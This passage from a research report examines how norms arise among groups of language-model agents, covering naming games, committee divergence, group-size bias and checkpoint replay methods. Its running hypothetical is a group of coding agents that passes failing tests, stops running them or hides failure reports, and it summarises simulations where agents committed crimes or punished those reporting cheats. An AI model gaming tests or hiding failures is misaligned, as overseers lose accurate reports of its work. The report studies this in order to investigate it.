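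In all ten worlds, the agents at first contacted many others and then narrowed their attention to a few partners. This is good evidence of a strong tendency, but the true probability of the narrowing could still be as low as about 0.74. The study also took 37 measurements of each world, such as how densely the agents were connected and how often a conversation became a lasting tie. It classed 32 of these measurements as stable.

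A measurement counted as stable if its standard deviation across the ten worlds was less than 0.71 times its average. This is a lenient test, since a quantity that averages 100 could pass with a standard deviation of 70. Most measurements varied much less than that, and among the 31 that the study plots, the median standard deviation was 17% of the average. But the test is strict for measurements that average close to zero, because even a small variation is large relative to the average. The five measurements that failed describe whether agents preferred partners who resembled them, for instance by coming from the same region. Agents showed little such preference, so these measurements averaged close to zero, and their failure does not show that the worlds differed much in this preference.

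The partnerships varied far more from world to world than the totals did. Alisch and colleagues called a pair a "sustained dyad" once the two agents had been in contact for seven consecutive hours. Fifty agents can form 1,225 pairs, and on average about 81 became sustained dyads in each world. Across the ten worlds there were 544 different dyads, compared with about 81 if the same pairs had formed every time, and 370 of them appeared in only one world.

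Some pairs recurred more often than chance would explain. Two agents that each have many partners will often be paired again by chance. To account for this, Alisch and colleagues shuffled the partnerships within each world while keeping every agent's number of partners the same, then counted how often pairs recurred in the shuffled data.

| Pair sustained in at least | Observed pairs | Expected if all pairs were equally likely | Expected given each agent's number of partners |
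|---|---|---|---|
| 1 world | 544 | 604.8 | 549.1 |
| 2 worlds | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| 3 worlds | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 worlds | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 worlds | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

The excess appears only among pairs that recurred in four or more worlds, which were 1.9 times as common as expected. A small set of pairs therefore had a real tendency to form, but a partnership in one world would still be a poor predictor of the same partnership in the next.

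What the agents said when they first met helps to explain this. Pairs with similar personalities were no likelier to last. But pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in the two hours around their first contact became sustained dyads at 1.24 times the usual rate. The personas were the same in every world, whereas the first conversation was a fresh draw each time. (Alisch and colleagues also swapped memories between agents, which is an edit and not a parallel run.)

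The study found that particular pairs recurred more than expected only with its main combination of model and personas. When Alisch and colleagues ran the same personas on Llama 4 Scout for another ten worlds, 11 pairs lasted in three or more worlds, against 21.4 expected, and none lasted in four. Three other collections of personas, each run in five worlds on the original model, also showed no excess. Five worlds are too few to settle the matter, since random sets of five from the original ten did not reliably show the effect either. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average agent kept up with 39 of its 49 possible partners. When agents are that sociable, nearly every pair would recur anyway, so recurrence would be weak evidence of favourite partners.

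When agents punish one another, the same pattern can also recur across runs with different values. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which learning programs, not language models, set prices in a simulated market. In 1,000 runs with identical settings, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer price cuts with temporary price wars, but the price they settled on varied from run to run. Populations in naming games, where agents earn points for choosing the same word, can likewise agree on different words in different runs.

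These results affect what an investigator should record for the coding group. Suppose that in every parallel run the agents end up reporting only about a tenth of the intermittent failures. In half the runs they mark the tests as passed, in others they stop running them, and in a few they move the reports to a file that nobody reads. An investigator who compared only the reporting rate would conclude that all the runs ended alike. That conclusion is right for a manager worried about unreported failures, but someone who wants to know why this group writes "known noise" needs a count of the separate habits.

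### Identical reruns and harmless rewordings

Exact repeatability removes only one source of variation, so the outcome can still be hard to predict. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) studies committees of five agents that discuss a policy question for 20 rounds and then choose among three options, so the outcome is a single decision rather than a norm. The twelve questions cover subjects such as health, immigration and climate. In each round, every agent writes an argument and states how strongly it favours each option.

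For their main experiment, Shimao and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a single graphics processor and had it always choose the most likely token. When they reran a committee with exactly the same input, the output was identical. They then gave the committees 20 versions of each question: the original, ten rephrasings and nine versions that changed only the formatting. They checked that each version kept the same facts, numbers and options.

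The committees diverged over the rounds and in many cases reached different decisions. Shimao and colleagues define decision fragility as one minus the share of versions that reach the most common decision. A fragility of 0.6 means the most common decision appears in 40% of the versions. With three options and 20 versions, fragility cannot exceed 0.65, because at least seven versions must agree.

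To follow the separation over time, the study averages the five agents' preferences in each round, which gives one point per committee. Write x_i(t) for the point that committee i has reached at round t. The distance between committees is then

D(t) = average over all pairs i, j of the distance between x_i(t) and x_j(t).

If the committees separate exponentially, log D(t) rises in a straight line. The divergence index λ is the slope of the line that best fits log D(t) from round 3 to round 20. A positive λ means the committees are moving apart, with the distance growing by a factor of about e^(17λ) over that period. The index resembles the Lyapunov exponent, which physicists use to measure how quickly nearby paths separate in a chaotic system. Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos, and exponential separation could not continue indefinitely because the preferences lie within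 a fixed range.

In the repeatable committees, λ was positive for nearly all twelve questions. Some of the sensitivity to wording existed before any discussion, since agents that voted once without hearing each other also gave different answers to different wordings. But in many cases, especially the most fragile ones, decisions varied more with discussion, so discussion tended to enlarge the differences that the wording had introduced.

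Shimao and colleagues also tested committees on commercial services at temperature zero, repeating exactly the same wording, and these runs separated as well. On one health question, λ was 0.022 for five agents on the same model with no assigned roles, so the distance grew by about half over the 17 rounds. Giving the agents roles, such as chair or advocate for welfare, raised λ to 0.054, and the distance grew by a factor of 2.5. Using several different models without roles raised λ to 0.095, a factor of five. With both roles and different models, λ was only 0.052, so the two effects do not add up.

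Each agent normally saw the last 15 arguments. When the researchers cut this to three, λ fell in all four questions they tested, and cutting it to one lowered λ in both questions where they tried it. This is probably because agents keep replying to an argument while it stays in their prompts, and those replies then enter the prompts too. In the coding group, shorter memories might make agent 4's "known noise" post less influential, because it would drop out of view sooner. But they would not remove a preference for a clear board that all twelve agents had learned in training.

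The order of messages can matter as well as their wording. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, sent the same five questions to GPT-2, a small early language model, in two orders at a temperature close to zero. In one order, the model agreed that it was fun to hurt people. In the reverse order, it answered the same question with one "Yes" followed by a string of "No"s. This is one example from an old model with no safety training, but it illustrates why a checkpoint should record the turn order.

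A repeatable committee gives the same decision in every exact rerun, but moving a line break in the question could change that decision. Anagnou and Salge compare runs under similar conditions, not identical ones, because tiny differences can send even a deterministic system to a different norm. For the coding group, the investigator could give each parallel run a slightly different wording of the instruction to report every failure, then check whether the share of runs that end in the norm changes.

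However, discussions that diverge do not always lead to different decisions. Suppose a committee chooses the option with the highest average preference. One committee ends with preferences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The distance between them is about 0.24, but both choose the first option. Two other committees end at 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20 and at 0.39, 0.41 and 0.20. The distance is only about 0.03, but they choose differently. λ therefore cannot replace a count of final decisions, and two logs of the coding group that have almost no sentences in common may still end in the same norm.

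### One model many times, or many models once

Whole simulated societies can also reach the same broad result in different ways. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in a town with a constitution, votes and limited resources for 15 simulated days. Its five versions differed only in which models ran the agents. All ten agents survived with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and with Gemini 3 Flash, but the Claude agents committed no crimes, while the Gemini agents' crimes kept accumulating to the end, although the rules forbade theft, violence and arson. With Grok 4.1 Fast, violence and arson spread and every agent was dead within four days. No agent survived in the GPT-5-mini world, and three survived in a world that mixed the four models.

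Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times. They report that the numbers changed from run to run while the broad character of each world stayed the same, and they plot one representative run for each. If this is right, a town's fate depended on the choice of model but little on sampling luck. The evidence that luck mattered little is thin without a count of runs and outcomes. If a version ran three times and ended the same way each time, the true probability of that ending could still be below 0.4. "Broad character" is also vague, and a reader who sees one run per world cannot check how much variation it covers. A high crime count also does not show that the agents expected crime of one another, as a norm would require.

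*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) came closer to studying a norm. In its game, twelve agents each start with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents meet in pairs, and one of each pair can give some of its units to the other, who receives twice the amount. No two agents meet more than once, but donors learn how the recipient has treated others, so agents can benefit from their own generosity only through reputation. After twelve rounds the richer half survive, and six new agents write strategies after reading those of the survivors. The experiment runs for ten generations.

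Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned much more than groups on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups on GPT-4o. For each model, the results also varied between seeds. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the groups are sensitive to their initial conditions, especially the strategies the first agents happen to write. This is plausible because later agents read the survivors' strategies, so an early idea can persist for generations.

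Those first strategies count as luck if the run starts before the agents write them, and as initial conditions if it starts from a checkpoint just afterwards. To tell how much they matter, an investigator could have the agents write ten different sets of first strategies, save a checkpoint after each, and run ten control replays from every checkpoint. If replays from the same checkpoint end alike while those from different checkpoints do not, the first strategies largely decide the outcome. If replays from the same checkpoint differ as much as those from different checkpoints, the outcome is decided by luck after the checkpoint.

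The example most like the coding group comes from an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge summarise. Agents in that experiment could punish cheats, and could also punish those who let cheats go unpunished. When the researchers told the agents to be very bold and vengeful, the usual arrangement reversed in two of ten runs. Nearly everyone cheated, and the agents that punished cheating were themselves punished, apparently because others saw them as disrupting order. The same thing happens to a coding agent that reports a failure and is told to keep the board clear. The experiment shows that the reversal can happen, but two runs out of ten are compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so estimating how often it happens would take many more runs.

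## What decides whether chance or a shared bias picks the norm?

Parallel runs show how often a norm appears, but not what pushed the agents towards it. In sampling drift, agents move towards an option because of which messages they happened to sample, so different runs move in different directions. A shared bias is a leaning that all the agents have, usually because they run on the same model, and it pushes every run in the same direction. A restart may therefore be enough to change a norm that arose by chance, but probably not one that arose from a shared bias.

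Most of the evidence comes from the naming game, in which agents settle on an arbitrary word. Each agent uses the winning word because the others do, so the word is a convention. It is not a drifted norm, because the agents have no earlier practice to depart from.

### Conventions in the naming game

In a naming game, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random and asks each to choose a word from the same list. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ, but there is no reward for agreement across the whole group.

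Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents on four models from 2023 and 2024. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent saw its last five encounters, including both players' choices, but was not told in the prompt that it belonged to a population. The program shuffled the list of words every time so that no word could benefit from its position.

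With ten letters on the list, each group settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups chose some letters much more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to Q and M and ran 40 groups on each model. They also asked agents with no history to choose between the two letters thousands of times.

| Model | Fresh agents choosing M | Runs won by M | Runs won by Q |
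|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 14 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 4 |

None of the figures for fresh agents differs significantly from 50%, yet M won every run on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Fresh Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less often than Q. After 40 wins in 40 runs, M's true chance of winning could still be as low as about 0.93. Claude's 26-to-14 split is consistent with equal chances, since 40 fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time.

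With the same model, chance can pick the norm for one pair of words but not for another. Llama 3 agents settled on F in 24 of 40 runs when choosing between F and J, but on X in all 40 runs when choosing between X and Y.

### A bias that appears only with experience

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the preference for M to how agents respond to mixed histories. After one encounter, Llama 3.1 agents almost always kept their letter if it had matched their partner's and switched to their partner's if it had not. This rule is the same for Q and M, so the choices stayed balanced overall.

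The imbalance appeared at the third choice. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M 84.8% of the time. If the letters in that history were swapped, an unbiased agent would choose Q just as often, but these agents chose it only 45.1% of the time. Across all likely histories, M's share rose to 56.3%. From then on, agents met M more often, matched on it more often and so kept using it. A version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions also developed a bias, so that training cannot be the only source.

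Testing agents in isolation would miss a bias that appears only after they see how others act. A fresh coding agent might report the same failing test in all of a thousand trials, but show a bias only after seeing one colleague report such a failure and another dismiss it as noise. A better test would give the agent histories from the log, along with copies in which the two responses are swapped.

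### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also started groups in full agreement on one letter, then added agents that always used the other. They looked for the smallest number of these committed agents that would make the rest switch.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
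| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Claude groups gave up either letter equally easily, which fits their nearly even results in the earlier runs. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q switched to M even without any committed agents. Of these results, this comes closest to a drifted norm, because the groups abandoned a practice that all their members had shared.

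A small minority can overturn a convention even if that convention emerges regardless of sampling luck. M won all 40 runs on Llama 3, but six determined agents out of 48 could replace it. So even if the passed-tests norm returned in every control replay, a few agents that kept reporting failures might be enough to end it.

### How sampling alone breaks a tie

A group can agree on a label even if no agent leans towards it, with or without experience. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) explains how, using a simple mathematical model with N agents and K possible labels. Agent i has a belief vector x_i that gives its probability of using each label, so the K entries add up to 1.

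At each step, the model picks a speaker S and a listener L at random. The speaker draws m labels from its belief vector and sends them. The message y records each label's share of the draws, so with m = 1 it has a 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the others. The listener then moves part of the way towards the message:

new x_L = (1 − α) x_L + α y.

The adaptation rate α lies between 0 and 1. If α = 1, the listener fully adopts the message, and if α is close to 0, the listener barely changes its belief.

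Suppose twelve agents all start with the belief vector (0.5, 0.5) over labels A and B, and let α = 0.2 and m = 1. If the first speaker says A, the listener moves to (0.6, 0.4), and the group's average belief in A rises from 0.5 to about 0.508. The speaker was equally likely to say B. Either way, the next message is slightly more likely to repeat the first, and nothing in the model pulls the group back toward an even split.

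The tie breaks because a speaker with mixed beliefs has to pick one word. If the speaker could send its whole belief vector, the listener would receive (0.5, 0.5) and its own beliefs would not change. Tanaka calls the movement caused by picking one word memetic drift, which is the same as sampling drift.

Tanaka tracks agreement with U, the sum of the squares of the group's average beliefs. U is 1/K at an even tie and 1 at full agreement. From a tie, each interaction raises it on average by

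(α² / mN²) × (1 − 1/K).

Reaching consensus takes on the order of mN²/α² interactions. A single message moves the group's average by about α/N in a random direction, and a random walk with steps of that size needs about (N/α)² steps to cross a fixed distance. If each message contains m draws, averaging them makes the random steps smaller, and the walk takes m times as long. Doubling the group therefore quadruples the total number of interactions and doubles the number per agent.

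Tanaka tested these predictions on groups of N = 2 to 32 agents running on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents chose among three made-up labels and received no reward for matching. As the groups grew, the early movement towards agreement weakened roughly as 1/N², and the time to consensus grew roughly as N². Each size had only five runs, and the consensus times exclude the slowest runs, which had not agreed by the end. In a separate test with four GPT-4o agents, sending more labels per message slowed the early movement about as much as predicted.

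### Why a small copy can mislead

A slight bias matters more in a larger group. In Tanaka's model, let h be a bias that multiplies the odds of a speaker choosing label A by e^h. The balance between bias and luck depends on

Γ_h = (mN/α) h,

and the chance that A wins from an even start is approximately 1/(1 + e^(−Γ_h)). With h = 0.05, an agent with evenly balanced beliefs says A about 51% of the time. If m = 1 and α = 1, A wins about 60% of runs with 8 agents, 98% with 80, and practically all of them with 800. A small group reaches agreement by luck before the bias has had much effect. In a large group each message counts for little, so the bias has time to accumulate.

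Tanaka gives a second version of the quantity for agents that exaggerate their beliefs when they speak. Before choosing a word, the speaker raises each of its probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. If T is below 1, this favours whichever label the speaker already prefers. The corresponding quantity is

Γ_T = (mN/α) |1/T − 1|,

where m is again the number of labels per message, N the number of agents and α the adaptation rate. Sampling drift dominates when Γ_T is well below 1, and exaggeration dominates when it is well above 1. With m = 1, α = 1 and T = 0.95, Γ_T is about 0.42 for 8 agents and 42 for 800. Exaggeration does not favour A or B in itself, and from an exact tie each would still win half the time. But in a large group it reliably enlarges a small lead, so a slight leaning that all the agents share can decide the outcome.

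Tanaka ran groups of 8 and 800 GPT-4o agents, with "Dog" and "Cat" as the labels. The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800. The values 0.42 and 42 come from assumed settings, not measurements of GPT-4o, but the runs show the change that the theory predicts.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured the change over a much wider range of sizes. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every one of these histories, then simulated large groups from the stored probabilities without calling the model again. The simulations agreed closely with direct runs. For groups based on GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the chance of agreeing on "African"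 grew steadily with size:

| Agents | Chance of agreeing on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

Replaying a thousand-agent population with only ten agents would suggest that the other word had a better than one-in-four chance of becoming the norm, when it had almost none. A small replay can even predict the wrong word. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

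The bias can also change with population size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) examined groups of 20 to 500 agents on three models. As the groups grew, the majority's influence held steady or grew stronger, while the agents' bias towards a particular opinion tended to shrink. Measuring the bias in a small copy of a population might therefore overestimate the bias in the full population.

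These results mostly concern choices that start out close to even. *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, which presents the same mathematical model as Tanaka's paper, applies it to near-ties in which several options are defensible. The coding group starts far from a tie, because its instructions say to report every failure. Tanaka's approximation can also handle an uneven start. If p₀ is the group's initial average belief in an option, the chance that the option wins is

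(1 − e^(−2Γ_h p₀)) / (1 − e^(−2Γ_h)).

Suppose each coding agent initially has a 5% chance of passing a failing test, and let α = 0.5, m = 1 and h = 0.2 in favour of passing. The chance that passing takes over is about 38% with 12 agents and 99% with 120. Without any bias, it would be 5% at either size. A habit that looks like an accident in a small group could therefore be nearly inevitable in a large one. These figures are illustrative, since the model assumes random pairs, whereas the coding agents all read one board. Replays should still keep the original number of agents wherever possible. If that costs too much, the investigator can run several smaller sizes and check whether the result still changes with size.

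### Long-run favourites and accidents of history

The outcome also depends on how long the group runs. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) analyses games in which people do well by matching one another, such as choosing a side of the road. In each period, players drawn at random from a large population look at a sample of what earlier players did and choose the best reply to it. The population settles on a convention and stays there if nobody makes mistakes, but if players occasionally make them, enough mistakes will sometimes coincide to tip the population into a different convention.

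Some conventions need more coinciding mistakes to overturn than others. Young shows that when mistakes become very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time in one convention, which he calls stochastically stable. He can calculate which convention from the game and how the players learn, without knowing the population's history.

The convention in force at any given time may still be an accident. Suppose a population leaves convention A once in 10,000 rounds on average, and convention B once in 100. In the long run, it spends about 99% of its time in A. But if it lands in B early on by chance, it has about a 67% chance of staying there for the next 40 rounds. If mistakes were rarer, the population would take longer to leave either convention, so an accidental one could last longer.

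The Llama 3 groups in the naming game fit this pattern. M won every run from a fresh start, but groups that started in agreement on Q stayed with Q if left undisturbed. Parallel runs from a fresh start would therefore make Q look almost impossible, while control replays from a checkpoint where every agent already used Q would make it look inevitable. Each result would be correct for its starting point.

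Young's theory assumes that players make mistakes independently. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) argues that the theory can give unrealistic results when players can act together. Agents on a message board can act together, and a few that agree to report every failure could end a contrary habit much sooner than scattered mistakes would.

### Are the agents repeating their training data?

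Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the naming-game agents may just be reproducing patterns from research in their training data, which probably includes papers about games of this kind. A model that recognises the game might have learned from them that players repeat a successful choice and that the group ends up agreeing.

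To test this, Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and said to repeat a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that renaming the options would hide the game from the models, and would want to see a completely new game or strict control over the training data. They also object that the simulation code makes agreement more likely by design, because one of its rules narrows an agent's options after a match.

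In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the rule as a standard part of the naming game. They add that agreement within a pair does not explain agreement across a population, since different pairs first settle on different words. When asked whether they faced one player or many, the models always answered one. If agents kept to their first successful word, as the models recommended, the group would stay divided.

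They also point out that no textbook specifies whether Q or M should win. Groups on different models favour different words, and committed minorities can overturn an established one, which would not happen if the agents were following a script. Llama 3.1 also abandoned Q unprompted, which a model that had learned to keep a winning word would not do.

The reply makes it very unlikely that the agents converged on a winner they had memorised in training. It does not rule out that training contributed to their tendency to converge, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that data contamination is a serious problem for this kind of research. Both sides could be partly right if training gives the agents their habits of response and their encounters determine which word they settle on.

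All agents on the same model share the same training, and changing the seed does not change it. Even a norm that returns in every replay may therefore depend on which model was chosen. Flint and colleagues found that groups on Qwen and Phi agreed on "her" while groups on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agreed on "his", even though single agents on all four models had nearly the same initial preferences.

Repeating the runs with other models helps to separate the explanations:

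| With new seeds | With new models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome varies | Outcome varies | Sampling drift has a large role |
| Outcome stays the same | Outcome varies | A bias of the original model |
| Outcome stays the same | Outcome stays the same | A bias common to the models, or a feature of the task, prompt or starting state |

Agreement among models is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because the models share much of their training text. Running groups on a new model from round 0 shows whether the norm would arise on that model. If the investigator switches models at round 10 instead, the new model reads messages and memories that the old one wrote, so the replays show only whether it would continue what the old one began.

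*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) used a check that takes less compute than full reruns. It gave two other models 240 agent histories from naming games on Gemini 2.0 Flash and asked them to make the next choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2%. This suggests that the models follow similar rules from one encounter to the next. But the check cannot replace full reruns, because the remaining disagreements could consistently favour one word, and that small bias could grow over many encounters.

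### Runs that never settle on one convention

A group may also fail to agree on a norm. Flint and colleagues found that large groups of Llama 3.1 agents often stayed divided between "old" and "young", and between "less" and "more". Their analysis shows that agreement on either "less" or "more" is unstable, so a group that gets close to it moves away again.

Groups are more likely to end up divided when there are limits on who can talk to whom. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran 432 naming games with 16 agents, each of which could meet only three fixed neighbours. They used eight arrangements of these links, ten letters, and memories of two, five or ten encounters. Half the runs were down to three letters or fewer after about 200 encounters, but only a minority had reached a single letter after 400. The games continued to 1,600 encounters, and some groups stopped converging with several letters still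 in use.

Division lasted longest in the networks with tight clusters or a few central links. Neighbours in a cluster reinforced one another's choice while other clusters settled on different letters. Longer memories left more letters in use in every network. In the clustered and centralised networks, agents with the longest memory settled into their final pattern after about 190 encounters, compared with 615 in the more evenly connected ones, but that pattern was more divided. They still matched in 89% of encounters near the end, because most encounters were with neighbours who used the same letter.

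A high rate of agreement between pairs therefore does not show that the whole population shares a norm. If the coding agents worked in three small teams with separate boards, each team might handle failing tests consistently but differently from the other teams.

The investigator needs to decide in advance how to count runs that end with the group divided. Suppose that 100 control replays end with the agents passing failed tests in 55 runs, reporting failures in 15, and divided in 30. The outcome probability is 0.55 if all the runs are counted. Leaving out the divided runs would raise it to 0.79, which is the chance of the norm given that the group agrees on something.

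## When did the norm become likely?

Control replays from a single checkpoint estimate how likely the norm was at that moment. Repeating them from a series of checkpoints gives estimates p(0), p(10), p(20) and so on, which show how that probability changed during the run. If the estimate rises sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, the change that made the norm likely happened between them. Biologists developed this method to explain one unusual population of bacteria.

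### Bacteria restarted from the freezer

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started an experiment with twelve almost identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. His team moves each population to fresh liquid every day and freezes a sample every 500 generations. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and far more citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take in when oxygen is present. No population could use the citrate for more than 30,000 generations, but by generation 31,500 some bacteria in one population could.

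Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, describes work he first published with Borland and Lenski in 2008, which tested two explanations. One was that the ability needed an extremely rare mutation that was equally likely at any time. The other was that an earlier mutation may have made the ability more likely to evolve, in which case bacteria from after that mutation should gain the ability more often than bacteria from before it.

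The researchers thawed samples from 16 points in the population's history and grew new cultures from individual cells that could not use citrate. In the first of three experiments, they kept 72 cultures under the original conditions for about 3,700 generations. In the other two, they spread very large numbers of cells on plates where citrate was the main food, and waited 59 days in one and 45 in the other.

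| Generation of the restarted bacteria | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 150 | 4 of 1,200 |
| 30,500 to 32,500 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 150 | 4 of 800 |

Only 17 of the 3,212 cultures evolved citrate use, and all 17 came from bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. To test whether this could be luck, the researchers calculated the average generation of the bacteria that succeeded, then reassigned the successes at random a million times and counted how often the average was at least as late as the real one. This happened in 0.85% of reshuffles for the first experiment, 0.07% for the second and 8% for the third. The third experiment was the largest but gave the weakest evidence, mainly because two of its eight successes came from a single cell line from generation 20,000.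 Combined, the three results would arise by luck less than once in 10,000 times, so a rare mutation that was equally likely in every generation cannot be the whole explanation.

Citrate use remained unlikely even after the preparatory change. When Blount and his co-workers retested seven of the successful cell lines, only 2 of 280 new cultures evolved the ability. Because an outcome can still be improbable after a large relative rise, investigators should report its probability before and after a jump.

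One plate produced 137 citrate-using colonies, but the researchers counted it as one success, because a single early mutation can leave many descendants. Agents can similarly copy a habit from one another, so if eleven coding agents adopt it in one replay, that replay counts as one success.

### A hundred replays from every generation

Computers make it practical to restart a population far more often. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, adapt the method to genetic programming, in which a computer breeds programs by copying the better ones with random changes. They divide it into five steps:

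1. Choose an outcome, and a run in which it occurred.
2. Record the state of that run at the points from which to restart it.
3. Replay the run many times from each point, with new seeds and the original settings.
4. Measure whether each replay reached the outcome.
5. Compare the shares across the points to find where they changed.

For the first step, they recommend choosing rare outcomes. If fifty parallel runs all end the same way, the outcome was already close to certain at the start, so there is no later point at which it became likely. For the second, they recommend saving the whole population, since a sample of its members can bias the replays. They saved nothing during their first runs, then reran the interesting ones with the same seeds and recorded every generation. Investigators can seldom do this with language-model agents because a rerun with the same seeds may go differently.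 They need to save checkpoints during the original run.

The third step requires choosing how long each replay runs. Ferguson and Lalejini stop every replay at the same total number of generations as the original, so later restarts get less time. Blount's first experiment instead gave every culture about the same number of new generations. With a common end point, the probability of the outcome can fall simply because less time remains. Replays of equal length avoid this, but they show only how prone the population has become to the outcome. Since p(t) is the chance of the norm at round 40, every replay should end at that round, so a replay of the coding group from round 30 should last ten rounds.

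In their demonstration, Ferguson and Lalejini bred populations of 500 programs for 200 generations. The programs had to sort whole numbers into those below 1,000, those above 2,000 and the rest. Of 1,000 populations, only three produced a perfect program, and in 529 the best program got stuck at solving 75% of the training cases. The researchers then replayed the three successful populations 100 times from every generation up to the one in which the solution appeared.

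In Population A, the chance of success jumped from 1% to 40% at generation 39. The best program's score stayed at 75%, where it had been since generation 28. By generation 57, nearly every replay succeeded, though the original population took another 18 generations to produce its solution.

In Population B, the chance jumped from 5% to 62% at generation 93, just as the best score rose from 75% to 76%. Earlier estimates ranged from 0% to 13%, but most of that variation could be noise. Even if the true chance had stayed at 5%, running 100 replays from each of about ninety generations would typically have given a lowest count of 0 or 1 success and a highest of about 11.

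Population C improved well beyond the 75% mark without becoming more likely to succeed, and for a time its chance of success fell substantially. That chance did not rise by much until generation 170, about when the population found the solution.

The benefit of using citrate may also have declined for a time in the bacteria. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, studied how useful the ability would have been earlier in the population's history. According to Blount and colleagues' summary, it would have helped the ancestor slightly, but adaptation to glucose then made it harmful, and it became slightly helpful again only after further mutations. The replays could not have revealed this dip because the early cultures had no successes, so their count could not drop any lower.

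### What makes an outcome likely and what completes it

Ferguson and Lalejini distinguish potentiating events, which make an outcome more likely, from actualizing events, which bring it about. In the bacteria, the actualizing event was the mutation that let a cell take in citrate. A potentiating mutation had occurred by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before the actualizing one.

A potentiating event need not be beneficial when it occurs. Ferguson and Lalejini describe an earlier experiment in which simulated organisms evolved the ability to learn associations. One mutation raised the chance of this by 64 percentage points, even though it was harmful at the time. It occurred 26 steps before the mutation that completed the ability. Blount and colleagues report a similar case from another of Lenski's twelve populations. One lineage was less fit than its rival but eventually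 displaced it, and replays showed that it was more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations.

In the coding group, the norm counts as established once nine of the twelve agents usually pass intermittently failing tests. The ninth agent's first wrongly passed test might therefore complete the norm. But if that agent had held out, another might have taken its place a round later, so counting adopters can put too much weight on this event. The event that made the norm likely could have come much earlier and been unrelated to passing tests. For example, in round 13, when only three agents had the habit, an agent might have proposed that the board carry only urgent messages. That proposal could have changed p(t) without changing the number of adopters in that round.

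### A curve for the coding group

Suppose the investigator runs 40 control replays of the coding group from each of four checkpoints, with these results:

| Restart from | Replays ending in the norm | Estimate of p(t) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 4 of 40 | 10% | 4–23% |
| Round 10 | 6 of 40 | 15% | 7–29% |
| Round 20 | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55–82% |
| Round 30 | 38 of 40 | 95% | 83–99% |

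The intervals are Wilson intervals. If k of n replays end in the norm and q = k/n, the limits are

[q + z²/2n ± z √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler formula, q ± z √(q(1 − q)/n), works poorly near 0% and 100%. For 38 of 40, it would put the upper limit at about 102%.

The norm was improbable at the start, though its chance could have been almost one in four. By the end of round 10, agent 4 had posted "known noise" and two others had copied it, but the norm was still unlikely. The estimated chance rose by 5 percentage points from round 0 to round 10, with a 95% interval from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 20, so these posts may have raised the chance a little or not at all. An account that treats everything after agent 4's post as a consequence of it would therefore be wrong about when the outcome was decided.

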